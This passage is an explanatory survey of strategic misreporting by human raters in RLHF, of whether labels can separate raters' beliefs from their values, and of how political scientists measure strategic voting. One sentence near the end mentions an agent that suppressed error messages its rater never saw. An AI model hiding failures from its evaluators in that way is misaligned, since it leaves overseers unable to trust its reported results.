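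*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with examples in which each answer has some amount of several features, and a rater's score is a weighted sum of those amounts. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The first rater values only detail, and the second values only warmth.

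| | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rater's true score | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true score | 0.5 | 0 |
| True average | **0.5** | 0.375 |
| First rater's score if she pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average the developer calculates | 0.25 | **0.375** |

The first rater gets B, which she prefers, by pretending to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, and the second rater gets nothing. The first rater can answer truthfully about A and B and lie about other pairs. For example, she has no preference between two equally detailed answers, so she loses nothing by picking the colder one.

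MaxMin-RLHF (2024), a method designed to protect minorities, can have the same weakness. It chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off rater. Suppose the second rater now values detail and warmth equally, at half a point each. With honest labels, the method chooses A, which gives both raters 0.5. If the first rater again pretends to dislike warmth, A appears to give her nothing, so the method chooses B. Her true score rises to 0.75, and the second rater's falls to 0.375.

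### How much damage one rater can do

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' general setting, k raters each label a fixed set of n pairs. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with her true weights. A strategic rater picks false weights and labels every pair as if they were hers. The developer wants the policy with the highest average score across raters. A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by using false weights than by labelling honestly, whatever the other raters do.

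They show that a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the value of the trained model. Their proof concerns Pessimistic Social Welfare, a 2024 method that estimates each rater's weights and maximizes the average. In a version with round numbers, ten raters value only accuracy and an eleventh values only humour, each at 1 point per unit. Nobody cares whether answers rhyme. Answer A has 9.9 units of accuracy, while answer B has 0.1 units of humour and 10 units of rhyme.

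A is worth 99 points to the group and B is worth 0.1. But the eleventh rater gets nothing from A, so she claims to value rhyme at 10 points per unit. B now appears to be worth 100 points, so the developer trains a model that rhymes. The eleventh rater gains 0.1 points, and the other ten lose 99 points in total.

The lie works because the method lets one rater claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. If the developer scaled everyone's weights to the same overall strength, her claim would add only 10 points to B. The proof also assumes unlimited labels. In a real dataset, the developer couldn't tell a preference of 10 points from one of 100, since in both cases the rater would choose the same answer practically every time.

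Most developers fit a single reward model to everyone's labels, so a rater's influence also depends on how many labels she supplies. Ordinary RLHF can still give raters a reason to misreport, because it combines labels much as a Borda count combines ranked votes, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. But the loss of nearly all value is a worst case for one research method.

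### The cost of removing the incentive

A developer might look for a strategyproof method, one under which raters never gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such method can do k times worse than the best policy. The proof turns elections into RLHF problems. Each candidate becomes a possible answer with its own feature. A rater values her first choice at 1, her second at just under 1, and all the others at almost nothing. An RLHF method that was strategyproof on these problems would also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, it would have to either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two answers.

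Suppose there are ten raters and the method picks the first rater's favourite answer. That answer is everyone else's last choice, and her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method's pick is worth about 1 point in total, while her second choice is worth almost 10. A method restricted to two answers fails whenever all the raters consider both nearly worthless.

Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't solve the problem. Gibbard showed in 1978 that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a random mixture of dictatorships and rules restricted to two options. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favourite, but they all share a second choice. Whoever wins the lottery picks her own favourite, which is worth about 1 point in total, while the shared second choice would be worth almost 10. Adding two-option rules barely helps if the shared second choice could be any of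 a very long list of answers, because each rule covers only two of them.

These cases arise only when raters disagree almost completely about which answer is best. When raters mostly want the same thing, even a dictatorship works well. The theorem also allows raters to have any preferences, so a developer who can rule some out may be able to do better.

### Taking the median of raters' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable. The algorithm has five steps:

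1. Calculate the MLE separately for each rater.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights behind her labels. The region shrinks as she labels more pairs.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination to get a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its average return under whichever of these medians is worst for it.
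5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

In the rhyming example, one rater reports a weight of 10 for rhyme and ten report 0. The median is 0, so the lie has no effect.

The algorithm avoids the impossibility result by assuming that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently. The best policy then maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. A rater who likes warmth can change the sign of its median only by pretending to dislike it, which would make the policy less warm. The detail and warmth example breaks this assumption because the developer had to choose between A's warmth and B's detail. Real answers involve similar trade-offs, since an answer can't be both very short and very thorough.

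Even under this assumption, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. Raters report labels rather than weights, and random variation in the labels can make a rater who mildly likes warmth look as if she dislikes it. She can guard against this by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this kind of exaggeration is harmless, because making a positive weight larger can't turn a positive median negative. They prove that, leaving out logarithmic terms,

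gain from misreporting ≤ constant × κ × √(d/n),

where d is the number of features and n is the number of pairs each rater labels. The factor κ is larger when a rater's pairs leave out more of what a policy might do. RLHF guarantees usually require data only about what the best policy would do, but a lie could push training towards almost any policy. To halve this limit on the gain, each rater has to label four times as many pairs.

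When raters are honest, or exaggerate only in this harmless way, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most

constant × √(d/k) + constant × κ* × k × √(d/n),

where κ* is like κ but covers only what the best policy would do. The first term is the cost of using the median instead of the average, and the second comes from errors in estimating the weights. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. To keep the second term steady after doubling the number of raters, each of them has to label four times as many pairs, so the developer needs eight times as many labels in total.

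The first term shrinks only if the median approaches the average as the group grows, which it doesn't do when opinions are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters give warmth a weight of −1 and 40% give it +4. The average is +1 and the median is −1, however many raters the developer hires. The median policy would be as cold as possible, even though the average weight favors warmth. The proofs also assume that the developer knows the relevant features and that values are weighted sums of them, whereas the reward models for language models are neural networks.

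Another approach is to make raters pay for the losses their reports cause others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses such schemes, called VCG after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. In the detail and warmth example, the first rater's lie leaves the second rater 0.5 worse off. If the first rater had to pay that amount, she would be left with 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, less than the 0.5 she gets by being honest. But a developer would have to express raters' values in money and then charge its own workers, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. Most payment schemes also cover only a single round of labelling. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that workers who label over many rounds have more opportunities to misreport and shape the final model.

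### When strategic votes lead to better decisions

The cases so far assume that each rater knows what she wants. If her preference depends on a fact she is unsure about, she can have good reason to vote strategically even in a simple majority vote between two options.

Han and colleagues give the example of a vote on stricter rules during an epidemic. Everyone wants the rules if the virus is high-risk and not otherwise. Each voter has private evidence, called a signal. If the risk is high, 90% of voters get a high-risk signal. If the risk is low, 40% still get one.

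Suppose ten people vote according to their signals, and an eleventh received the high signal. Her vote matters only if the others split five to five. If the risk were high, about nine of the ten would probably have voted to accept, so a tie is strong evidence that the risk is low. If both risk levels were equally likely initially, the odds of low risk after a tie are about 60 to 1, even counting her own signal. She should therefore vote to reject, although she would accept if she were deciding alone.

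A sincere voter in Han and colleagues' model votes as if she were the only one deciding, and a group of such voters can ignore everything its members know. In another example, the two risk levels are equally likely and each signal is right 80% of the time. All the voters have the same values:

| | Risk is high | Risk is low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the rules | 5 | 1 |
| Reject the rules | 0 | 2 |

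A voter with a low signal expects 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 from accepting and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from rejecting, so she votes to accept, as does a voter with a high signal. The vote is unanimous and wrong half the time. If eleven voters followed their signals instead, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. The same could happen with preference labels. If a mistake in a socket repair would be bad enough, every rater might choose the response that recommends an electrician, including raters who had good evidence that the repair instructions were safe.

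Han and colleagues want a group to choose the option that the majority would favour if everyone knew the facts. They prove that for large groups, there is always some pattern of voting that selects this option with near certainty. They also prove that a pattern does this if and only if no group of voters could gain more than a negligible amount by abandoning it. In these results, voters who want the same option whatever the facts always vote for it.

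The winning pattern may require some people to vote against their own evidence. In one case, 20% of voters always accept, 30% always reject, and the other half want to accept only if the risk is high. Accepting requires 60% of the vote. A high signal reaches 75% of voters if the risk is high and only 20% if it is low.

| How the undecided half votes | Votes to accept if risk is high | Votes to accept if risk is low |
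| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone follows their signal | 57.5% | 30% |
| 96% accept after a high signal and 48% after a low one | 62% | 48.8% |

When everyone follows their signal, the rules fail even if the risk is high. When nearly half the people with low signals vote to accept, the group makes the right decision in both cases.

This is consistent with Kleine Buening and colleagues' results, because their raters know their own values and want different things, whereas the voters who benefit here share a goal and lack information. But the benefit depends on a vote that one side wins outright, while a reward model fits the percentages. In the low-risk case, the strategic pattern raises support for accepting from 30% to almost 49%. A developer fitting a Bradley–Terry model to those votes would conclude the group was nearly indifferent, even though 80% of its members would reject the rules if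 they knew the risk was low. Also, where only one rater judges each pair, as with most InstructGPT comparisons, there are no other votes on that pair that could tie.

Han and colleagues' voters also know how accurate the signals are and how many people of each type are voting. They cannot discuss their evidence before voting, whereas raters often can if the developer lets them. Sharing what they know would be simpler for raters than working out what a tie would mean.

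### Would raters know enough to do this?

To steer a model effectively, a rater would need to know what the other raters want, how the developer pools labels, and how training on one label affects other answers. The rater who reported 90 needed to know only two numbers and a formula. In a project like InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors and a neural network as the reward model, even the developer would find it hard to predict the effect of one person's labels.

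But raters can try to influence a model without knowing any of this. A rater may believe that the model copies whatever raters choose. If she is wrong, she may not get the model she wants, but her labels will still differ from the ones she would otherwise have given.

People adjust their behaviour to what they think an algorithm learns from. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with 750 people and a music player built for the study. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study would learn about people's musical preferences. In a second listening session, they gave each participant one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. People told that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as people told that it mainly used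 listening time. Behaviour also differed between participants who expected recommendations and those who did not, which suggests that participants were not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

Clicking "like" more often may be honest if it is simply the clearest way to tell the algorithm what you enjoy. But nearly half the participants said they acted strategically on real platforms, and some said they ignored content they liked to avoid being shown too much of it. These users expected to receive the recommendations themselves, whereas a paid rater shares the trained model with everyone else and may never use it.

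People also try to influence an AI that will not benefit them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these participants changed their responses to teach the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit directly. They kept doing so in a later session, even after learning that their choices would no longer train anything.

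The changes seem to come from a sense of fairness more than from careful calculation. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had participants train an AI to respond to offers that they or others would make later. Participants rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned them more at the time and could have taught the AI to accept unfair offers from them later. The strategic rater in Kleine Buening and colleagues' theorems, who chooses the labels that will bring her the best result, fits this behavior less well.

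There is little direct evidence about whether paid raters of language models behave like this. Unlike most of the public, they know that their choices train a model, but they may know little about how, and this could affect their labels. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI without reading how it would use them. They behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. Participants chose whether to read it, so the readers may have cared more about fairness to begin with. If reading did change their choices, a developer who explains the training process to raters may get more strategic labels, and raters who pay attention to the explanation will label differently from those who skip it.

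## Why labels alone cannot separate beliefs from values

A developer who suspects that raters' beliefs are affecting their labels generally cannot separate those beliefs from the raters' values by collecting more preference labels. This is an identification problem, meaning that data of this kind, however plentiful, cannot determine the quantity sought. The dead socket example is enough to prove this.

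### Two raters with the same labels

The confident and wary raters had the same values and chose differently. Now suppose that two raters choose alike but have different values. Both value a solved problem at 10 and a delay at 4. The confident rater still values harm to the user at −40 and puts the risk at 5%. A new rater, the tolerant rater, values harm at only −10 but puts the risk at 12.5%. If harm has a value of −H and the believed risk is p, the repair instructions in A beat waiting for an electrician by

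(1 − p) × 10 − p × H − 4 = 6 − p(10 + H).

This comes to 6 − 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 for the confident rater and 6 − 0.125 × 20 = 3.5 for the tolerant one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, both choose A 97% of the time, however many times the developer asks. The same is true of anyone else for whom p(10 + H) is 2.5, such as a person who gives harm a value of 0 and puts the risk at 25%.

Asking about other repairs does not help by itself. If a rater judges 100 repairs with different risks, the developer can estimate 100 products of the form p(10 + H), but there are 101 unknowns, the 100 risks and H. Doubling 10 + H and halving every risk leaves all the labels unchanged. The developer knows that no risk exceeds 100%, but this rules out very little. If the product for the most dangerous repair were 12, the developer could conclude only that H is at least 2.

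The difference between the two raters matters once their beliefs change. Suppose an electrician convinces both of them that the risk is 20%. A's advantage falls to −4 for the confident rater, who now chooses A 2% of the time, and to +2 for the tolerant rater, who chooses it 88% of the time. A reward model trained on their earlier labels would still score A 3.5 points higher for both raters.

The developer now knows p and can solve for H, which is 40 for one rater and 10 for the other. Asking each rater at the start to estimate the risk would have given the same result. The developer can also find H from a change in the raters' beliefs if he knows how many percentage points their estimates moved. If both raters raised their estimates by 10 points, A's advantage would be −1.5 for the first and +1.5 for the second. But if both learned that the repair was twice as risky as they had thought, the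 advantage would fall to 1 for both, and the developer still could not tell them apart.

*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) provides experimental evidence that new information can change feedback in this way. In the experiment, 211 people helped plan an elf's route to a cookie across a grid with cliffs. The goal was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was extremely slippery. Participants never saw the elf walk, so they couldn't revise their beliefs by watching her.

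The instructions changed how likely participants thought the elf was to slip, which in turn changed their feedback. This held whether participants compared routes, corrected them or interrupted the elf's plans. The researchers described the ground without saying which route to choose, although some participants may have taken the description as a hint. Because the researchers had set the goal, the trial shows that beliefs affect feedback but does not test whether a learner could recover unknown values from that feedback.

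### Votes in one election and in several

Election researchers have a similar problem, because they can see how people voted but not what they wanted. In *Do Voters Vote Ideologically?*, Degan and Merlo (2008) ask what evidence could refute one form of sincere voting, the hypothesis that people vote for the candidate whose political position is closest to their own.

Votes in a single election cannot refute the hypothesis that people vote for the candidate whose position is closest to their own. Whichever candidate a person chose, her own position might be right next to that candidate's. This is true for any number of candidates and political issues.

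Votes by the same person in several elections can refute the hypothesis that people vote for the candidate whose position is closest to their own. Suppose positions run from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, with presidential candidates at 2 and 6 and candidates for the House of Representatives at 4 and 8. A voter is closer to the left-hand presidential candidate if her position is below 4, and closer to the left-hand House candidate if it is below 6. If the hypothesis is true, a voter at 5 would choose the right-hand candidate for President and the left-hand one for the House. No voter would do the opposite, because her position would have to be both below 4 and above 6.

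With two issues, such as economic and social policy, each position is a point on a plane. An election between two candidates divides the plane along the straight line halfway between them. Two such lines normally cross and create four regions, one for each way of voting in two elections, so the hypothesis allows every combination. A third line can pass through only three of those regions, which makes seven in all. There are eight ways to vote in three elections, so a person who votes in the one way that has no region cannot be voting ideologically.

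In general, with m two-candidate elections and k issues, the number of voting combinations that the hypothesis allows is at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k),

where C(m, t) is the number of ways to choose t elections out of m. This is less than the total of 2^m whenever there are more elections than issues. With two issues and five elections, for instance, the hypothesis allows at most 16 of the 32 combinations.

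The test works only if researchers know the candidates' positions and each voter keeps the same position in every election. Voters may weigh the issues differently from one another, but each voter's weights must also stay the same. If her weights could change freely between elections, some set of weights would explain any combination of votes. The developer has the same problem with a rater who can hold a different belief about every repair.

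Degan and Merlo also consider voters who are unsure where the candidates stand, but assume that all voters perceive a given candidate the same way. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover two voters who want the same policies but disagree about what a candidate would do, the way the confident and wary raters disagree about the repair.

They applied the test to 6,240 voters in a national survey covering seven US presidential election years between 1972 and 2000. They took candidates' positions mainly from estimates based on votes in Congress. The last column below shows the share of possible combinations that the hypothesis allows, which is also how often a voter choosing by coin flip would pass the test if all the candidates' positions were known.

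| Votes examined | Dimensions of political position | Voters consistent with ideological voting | Combinations allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| President and House | 1 | 96.7% | 75% |
| President, House and, where there was a race, Senate | 1 | 92.2% | 50% or 75% |
| President, House and Senate | 2 | 99.7% | 87.5% |

Where a candidate's position was missing, Degan and Merlo chose the one that made the most votes fit, so these success rates are upper limits. The 99.7% is also less impressive because the hypothesis rules out only one combination in eight. The second row is the hardest test, and votes fit the hypothesis there much more often than coin flips would. But about three quarters of voters in the survey chose the same party for President and Congress, and voting that way always fits a left–right scale if every Democrat is to the left of the Republican opponent.

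Passing the test does not show that a voter is sincere, since a strategic voter might cast the same votes. In an earlier version of the paper, *Do Voters Vote Sincerely?* (2007), Degan and Merlo say that they are not testing sincere voting against strategic voting. Other researchers had treated split votes as evidence of strategy, but the results show that sincere voting can also explain most split votes. Failing the test would not show that a voter is insincere either, because politics might have more dimensions than Degan and Merlo assumed.

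### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why choosing the simplest explanation that fits people's behaviour is not enough to infer what they want. The paper divides an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward into actions, and includes the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. An explanation fits if its planner, given its reward, produces the observed behaviour.

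The proof assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations cannot help. Even then, any reward function fits the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. The learner therefore cannot rule out that the confident rater wants users to be hurt but is bad at bringing that about.

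That planner is absurd, and we might expect a preference for simple explanations to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation. They describe three explanations that are about as simple as any could be:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces the observed actions regardless.
- The person gets 1 point for every action she in fact takes and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the most immediate reward.
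- The person loses 1 point for every action she in fact takes, and always takes the action with the least immediate reward.

Each of these explanations requires a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward has to reproduce the behaviour. A learner that looked for the shortest explanation could therefore conclude that the confident rater simply likes choosing A.

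Simplicity also cannot distinguish the true planner and reward from a version with both reversed, in which the person wants the opposite of what she really wants and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. Both versions produce the same behaviour, and the reversed one is almost as simple because its program needs only two extra minus signs.

These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of human irrationality would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, and people disagree about what counts as irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how they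 reason, which it could not have learned from behaviour alone.

### Asking people what they expect

Economists have usually dealt with the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that economists should measure expectations instead. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, which Treiman and colleagues also used. Proposers often offer half the money, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that proposers care about fairness.

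Manski compares proposers who care only about their own money with fair-minded proposers who maximize the product of the two players' payoffs. He gives each of them one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance depends on the offer. With $12 to share, their best offers are as follows.

| Believed chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer's offer | Fair-minded proposer's offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
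| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for half | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for the whole sum | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer half, and two of those are selfish. An experimenter who asked proposers about their beliefs could tell the selfish from the fair-minded in the first and third rows. In the second row, both types offer $6, so the experimenter would also have to see how they behave when their beliefs change.

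Someone who makes a false assumption about people's beliefs can badly misjudge their values. Manski describes research on why young people stay in education. If they ignore their own ability when they estimate how much a degree would raise their earnings, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. Similarly, a developer who assumed the tolerant rater knew the true risk was 5% would conclude that she valued harm at −40, four times as bad as she really considers it.

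Manski finds it implausible that people's expectations are generally correct. A student estimating the benefits of a degree faces the same data limitations as the economists who study the question, and those economists disagree. He recommends asking people for the percent chance of an event. In one US survey, men on average put their chance of lacking health insurance a year later at 15%, and 15% of men in the next year's survey lacked it. But men put their chance of being burgled at 16%, when the actual rate was 5%. In another survey, Americans aged 15 and 16 on average put their chance of dying before age 20 at 20%, when the historical rate was 0.4%.

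Such errors do not prevent a researcher from inferring values, because the method requires only that people report the beliefs they act on, whether or not those beliefs are true. This is a much weaker assumption, but it can still fail. Some people say "50 percent" when they mean they have no idea, so Manski suggests letting them give a range. Rounding could also distort the result. In the socket example, if the confident rater said 10% when she was acting on a belief of 5%, the developer would infer that she valued harm at −15 instead of −40.

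Manski adds that researchers who have data on both choices and expectations still need untestable assumptions about how preferences vary across the population. Even a perfect record of beliefs may not be enough. Lang and colleagues describe a rater who never saw whether the agent had suppressed error messages, so no one could tell from her labels how she valued suppressing them.

### What an extra assumption buys

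Assuming that raters have correct beliefs is the easiest option, because the developer doesn't have to ask them anything. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examines the errors this assumption causes in simulations where the person underestimates how often actions go astray. The errors in the inferred reward were small when the false belief made little difference to behaviour. The socket example shows that a small difference in behaviour can also produce a large error. With a correct belief of 5%, the tolerant rater would choose A 99% of the time instead of 97%, but a learner that assumes she has that belief has to estimate her dislike of harm at four times its true value to explain the difference.

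A developer could instead assume that all raters have the same values and attribute their disagreements to beliefs. That assumption would be right for the confident and wary raters. But if the developer assumed that everyone valued harm at −40, the tolerant rater would appear to put the risk at 5%, and the developer would expect her to reject A if she learned that the risk was 20%.

Marklund and Van Roy's theorem, which recovers a rater's goal from her choices between clips, avoids this problem by assuming that her forecast depends only on where a clip ends. Researchers can also learn people's beliefs from tasks where the goal is already known. Suppose a developer pays both socket raters by results, with 10 points for a solved problem, 4 for a delay and −40 for harm. A's advantage is then 3.5 for the confident rater and −0.25 for the tolerant one, so they must put the risk at 5% and 12.5%.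 The developer can use these estimates to solve for the raters' own values from their ordinary labels, provided that the payments have not changed their beliefs.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use this two-step approach to learn from people's actions. They assume that a person acts almost optimally given her own beliefs about how the world works. They first look for the beliefs that best explain her actions on tasks with known goals, then use those beliefs to infer her goals on new tasks.

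Reddy and colleagues' method for inferring a person's beliefs from her actions needs several tasks with known goals. With only one task, any action could be explained by a belief that it leads straight to the goal. They also tried restricting the search to beliefs that resemble the truth, which helped when the simulated person's beliefs were similar to it.

In a simulated grid, the two-step approach learned accurate rewards from people with false beliefs, while a standard method that assumed their beliefs were correct failed. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-step approach.

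Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The program inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When it adjusted their controls to produce the movements they seemed to expect, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, although nobody could check them against what the players believed.

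Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, try the harder task of inferring rewards and false beliefs together from people's ratings of a robot's behaviour. In one simulation, the rater wrongly believed the robot's "up" and "down" controls were reversed. Their method recovered roughly the right rewards, while methods that assumed the rater's beliefs were correct learned nearly opposite rewards.

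In another experiment, people rated a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. Using an umbrella kept the robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a simpler mobile robot, and each group had 12 usable participants. Before rating anything, the humanoid group said they thought spills were more likely and cared more about the robot getting wet than the other group did. The method inferred both differences correctly from the ratings. A version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that the humanoid group cared less about the robot getting wet.

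This is encouraging, but the groups were small, and the study checked only whether the method got the direction of two differences right. Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't apply directly to their method, because they specify in advance how rewards and beliefs produce ratings. They acknowledge that different combinations of rewards and beliefs can still explain the same ratings. The socket example has this problem too, even though the developer knows that both raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

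Their method deals with the remaining ambiguity by starting from assumptions about which rewards and beliefs are likely. Applied to the socket labels, such a method would use these assumptions to select among all the combinations of risk and harm value for which p(10 + H) is 2.5. If a 5% risk and a harm value of −40 were the most likely combination under these assumptions, the method would give the tolerant rater the confident rater's values, however many labels she supplied.

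## How political scientists separate sincere from strategic votes

A voter who abandons her favourite candidate may like another candidate almost as much, or she may think that her favourite cannot win. Political scientists use the pivotal-voter formula to describe how a strategic voter weighs the two. For her, the value of voting for candidate k is

½ × Σ π(k, l) × (u_k − u_l), summed over all rivals l.

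u_k is the value she puts on a win for k, and the belief π(k, l) is the chance she gives to k and l finishing so close for first place that one more vote for k would matter. Spenkuch (2013) explains where the half comes from in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*. If k and l are tied without her vote, a coin toss would decide between them, and her vote makes k win outright. If k is one vote behind l, her vote turns a certain defeat into a coin toss. In both cases she gains half the difference between u_k and u_l. The formula leaves out three-way ties as too rare to matter, and her vote changes nothing in all other cases.

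Suppose three voters all value a Green win at 10 and a Conservative win at 0. They differ in what they think of Labour or in how they expect the election to go. The chances and the values of each vote below are in millionths.

| | Value of a Labour win | Chance of a close Labour–Conservative finish | Chance of each close finish involving the Greens | Value of voting Green | Value of voting Labour |
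| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro-Labour Green | 8 | 90 | 5 | 30 | **355** |
| Anti-Labour Green | 1 | 90 | 5 | **47.5** | 22.5 |
| Hopeful Green | 8 | 33 | 33 | **198** | 99 |

All three Greens are strategic, but only the pro-Labour Green votes insincerely, by voting Labour. The anti-Labour Green has the same beliefs about the parties' chances but votes Green because she hardly cares which of the other two parties wins. The hopeful Green has the same values as the pro-Labour Green but votes Green because she thinks the Greens have as good a chance as any other party.

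Multiplying every chance by a thousand would not change any of these choices. The formula therefore applies even to voters who think they are unlikely to decide the election, as long as they have a view about which close finish is most likely.

Like a developer with the socket labels, researchers who see only the votes cannot separate beliefs from values, because the formula multiplies beliefs by differences in value. A Labour vote could come from a Labour supporter or from the pro-Labour Green. If the voter follows the formula, researchers can conclude only that the chosen candidate is not her least favorite, since voting for her least favorite could only make the result worse. Degan and Merlo showed that votes in a single election cannot establish whether people voted sincerely or strategically. Researchers have therefore added survey answers, a second vote under different rules, or information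 about where voters live.

### What voters say about their votes

The simplest approach is to ask people which party they preferred and compare the answer with their vote. After the 1987 British general election, a survey let people explain their vote by saying that they preferred another party but it could not win locally, or by giving a reason in their own words. Alvarez and Nagler (1997), in *A New Approach for Modeling Strategic Voting in Multiparty Elections*, found that these explanations depended on the date of the interview. Among people using their own words, those interviewed six months after the election were more than twice as likely to report a strategic vote as those interviewed after one month.

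Alvarez and Nagler attribute this to a known survey error, in which more people claim to have voted for the winner as time passes. Suppose a Labour supporter voted Labour but later tells an interviewer that she voted for the Conservative who won. Her stated preference and vote differ, so she looks like a strategic voter. The increase over time was much smaller when people chose from a list of reasons. Geoffrey Evans has argued that those answers show no bias.

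Published estimates of strategic voting in that election ranged from 6.3% to 17%. Spenkuch cites the published version of the study, Alvarez and Nagler (2000), for the warning that survey design can change such estimates by up to a factor of seven.

To avoid relying on people's explanations, Alvarez and Nagler estimated how much each voter should like each party, given her political opinions, her view of the economy and characteristics such as her income. They also took into account how far behind each party had finished in her constituency at the previous election and how close the other two had been. They then predicted each person's vote twice, once using the real local situation and once supposing that all three parties had an equal chance. The two predictions differed for 7.2% of voters, and they counted these voters as strategic.

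That figure depends heavily on the model. The model correctly predicted 71% of reported votes, and it got about four times as many voters wrong as it classed as strategic. These errors make it doubtful that the model identified the right voters as strategic, although they do not count directly as strategic votes, because the method compares one prediction with another.

Most voters never have a reason to desert their favourite party, so a figure as low as 7.2% doesn't mean that few people are willing to vote strategically. In *Strategic Voting In British Elections*, Alvarez, Boehmke and Nagler (2004) therefore distinguish the share of all voters who vote strategically from the share who do so among those with the opportunity. They count voters as having the opportunity only if they prefer the party likely to come last of three in their constituency. Only 19% of voters were in this position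 in 1987, and 23% in 1997. By their model, 43% of these voters switched in 1987 and 64% in 1997, or about 8% and 15% of all voters.

When Alvarez and colleagues used people's own survey reports instead of a model, the rates fell to 17% and 30%. The two elections and the definition of opportunity were the same, so the change of method alone halved the estimate.

### How strongly votes respond to incentives

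Eggers and Vivyan also start from surveys, but they calculate how much each voter would gain by deserting her favourite. They used answers from 24,923 people in the British general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015, and proceeded as follows:

1. They took each person's ratings of the parties, on a scale from 0 to 10, as the values of having those parties' candidates elected.
2. They modelled the other ways the election in her constituency could have gone. The model is centred on the actual result and varies about as much as expert forecasts missed by. A party expected to get 30% of the vote, for instance, would typically end up within about 5 points of that.
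3. From this model they calculated the chance that each pair of parties would tie for first place.
4. They used the ratings and the chances to work out the expected result of each vote she could cast.

The tactical incentive τ is the expected value of a voter's best insincere vote minus the expected value of voting for her favourite. If the chances in the table are correct, τ is 325 for the pro-Labour Green and −25 for the anti-Labour Green. A purely strategic voter votes insincerely exactly when τ is positive.

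This calculation finds some incentives that a simpler rule would miss. In Colne Valley in 2010, the Conservatives won and Labour came a close third behind the Liberal Democrats. A Labour supporter would have done better to vote Liberal Democrat if she liked that party almost as much as Labour, but to stay with Labour if she disliked it almost as much as the Conservatives. Even a supporter of the second-placed party, whom Alvarez and colleagues' definition of opportunity excludes, could gain by switching to the leader if she was nearly indifferent between those two and strongly opposed to the third.

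About a third of the people in the surveys had a positive τ. Of these, 38.7% cast their best insincere vote, compared with 3.5% of everyone else. Eggers and Vivyan call the difference, about 0.35, strategic responsiveness. It would be 1 for a group of purely strategic voters and 0 for a group whose insincere votes were unrelated to the incentive. Voters were also more likely to cast their best insincere vote when the incentive was larger, and about half of those with the most to gain did so.

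Even these voters had very little to gain, since nobody could expect to improve the result by more than 0.0008 points on the ten-point scale. Eggers and Vivyan do not suggest that voters calculate such numbers. Someone who follows a rule of thumb or a friend's advice can be as responsive as someone who studies the polls.

Responsiveness differed more by age and income than by education:

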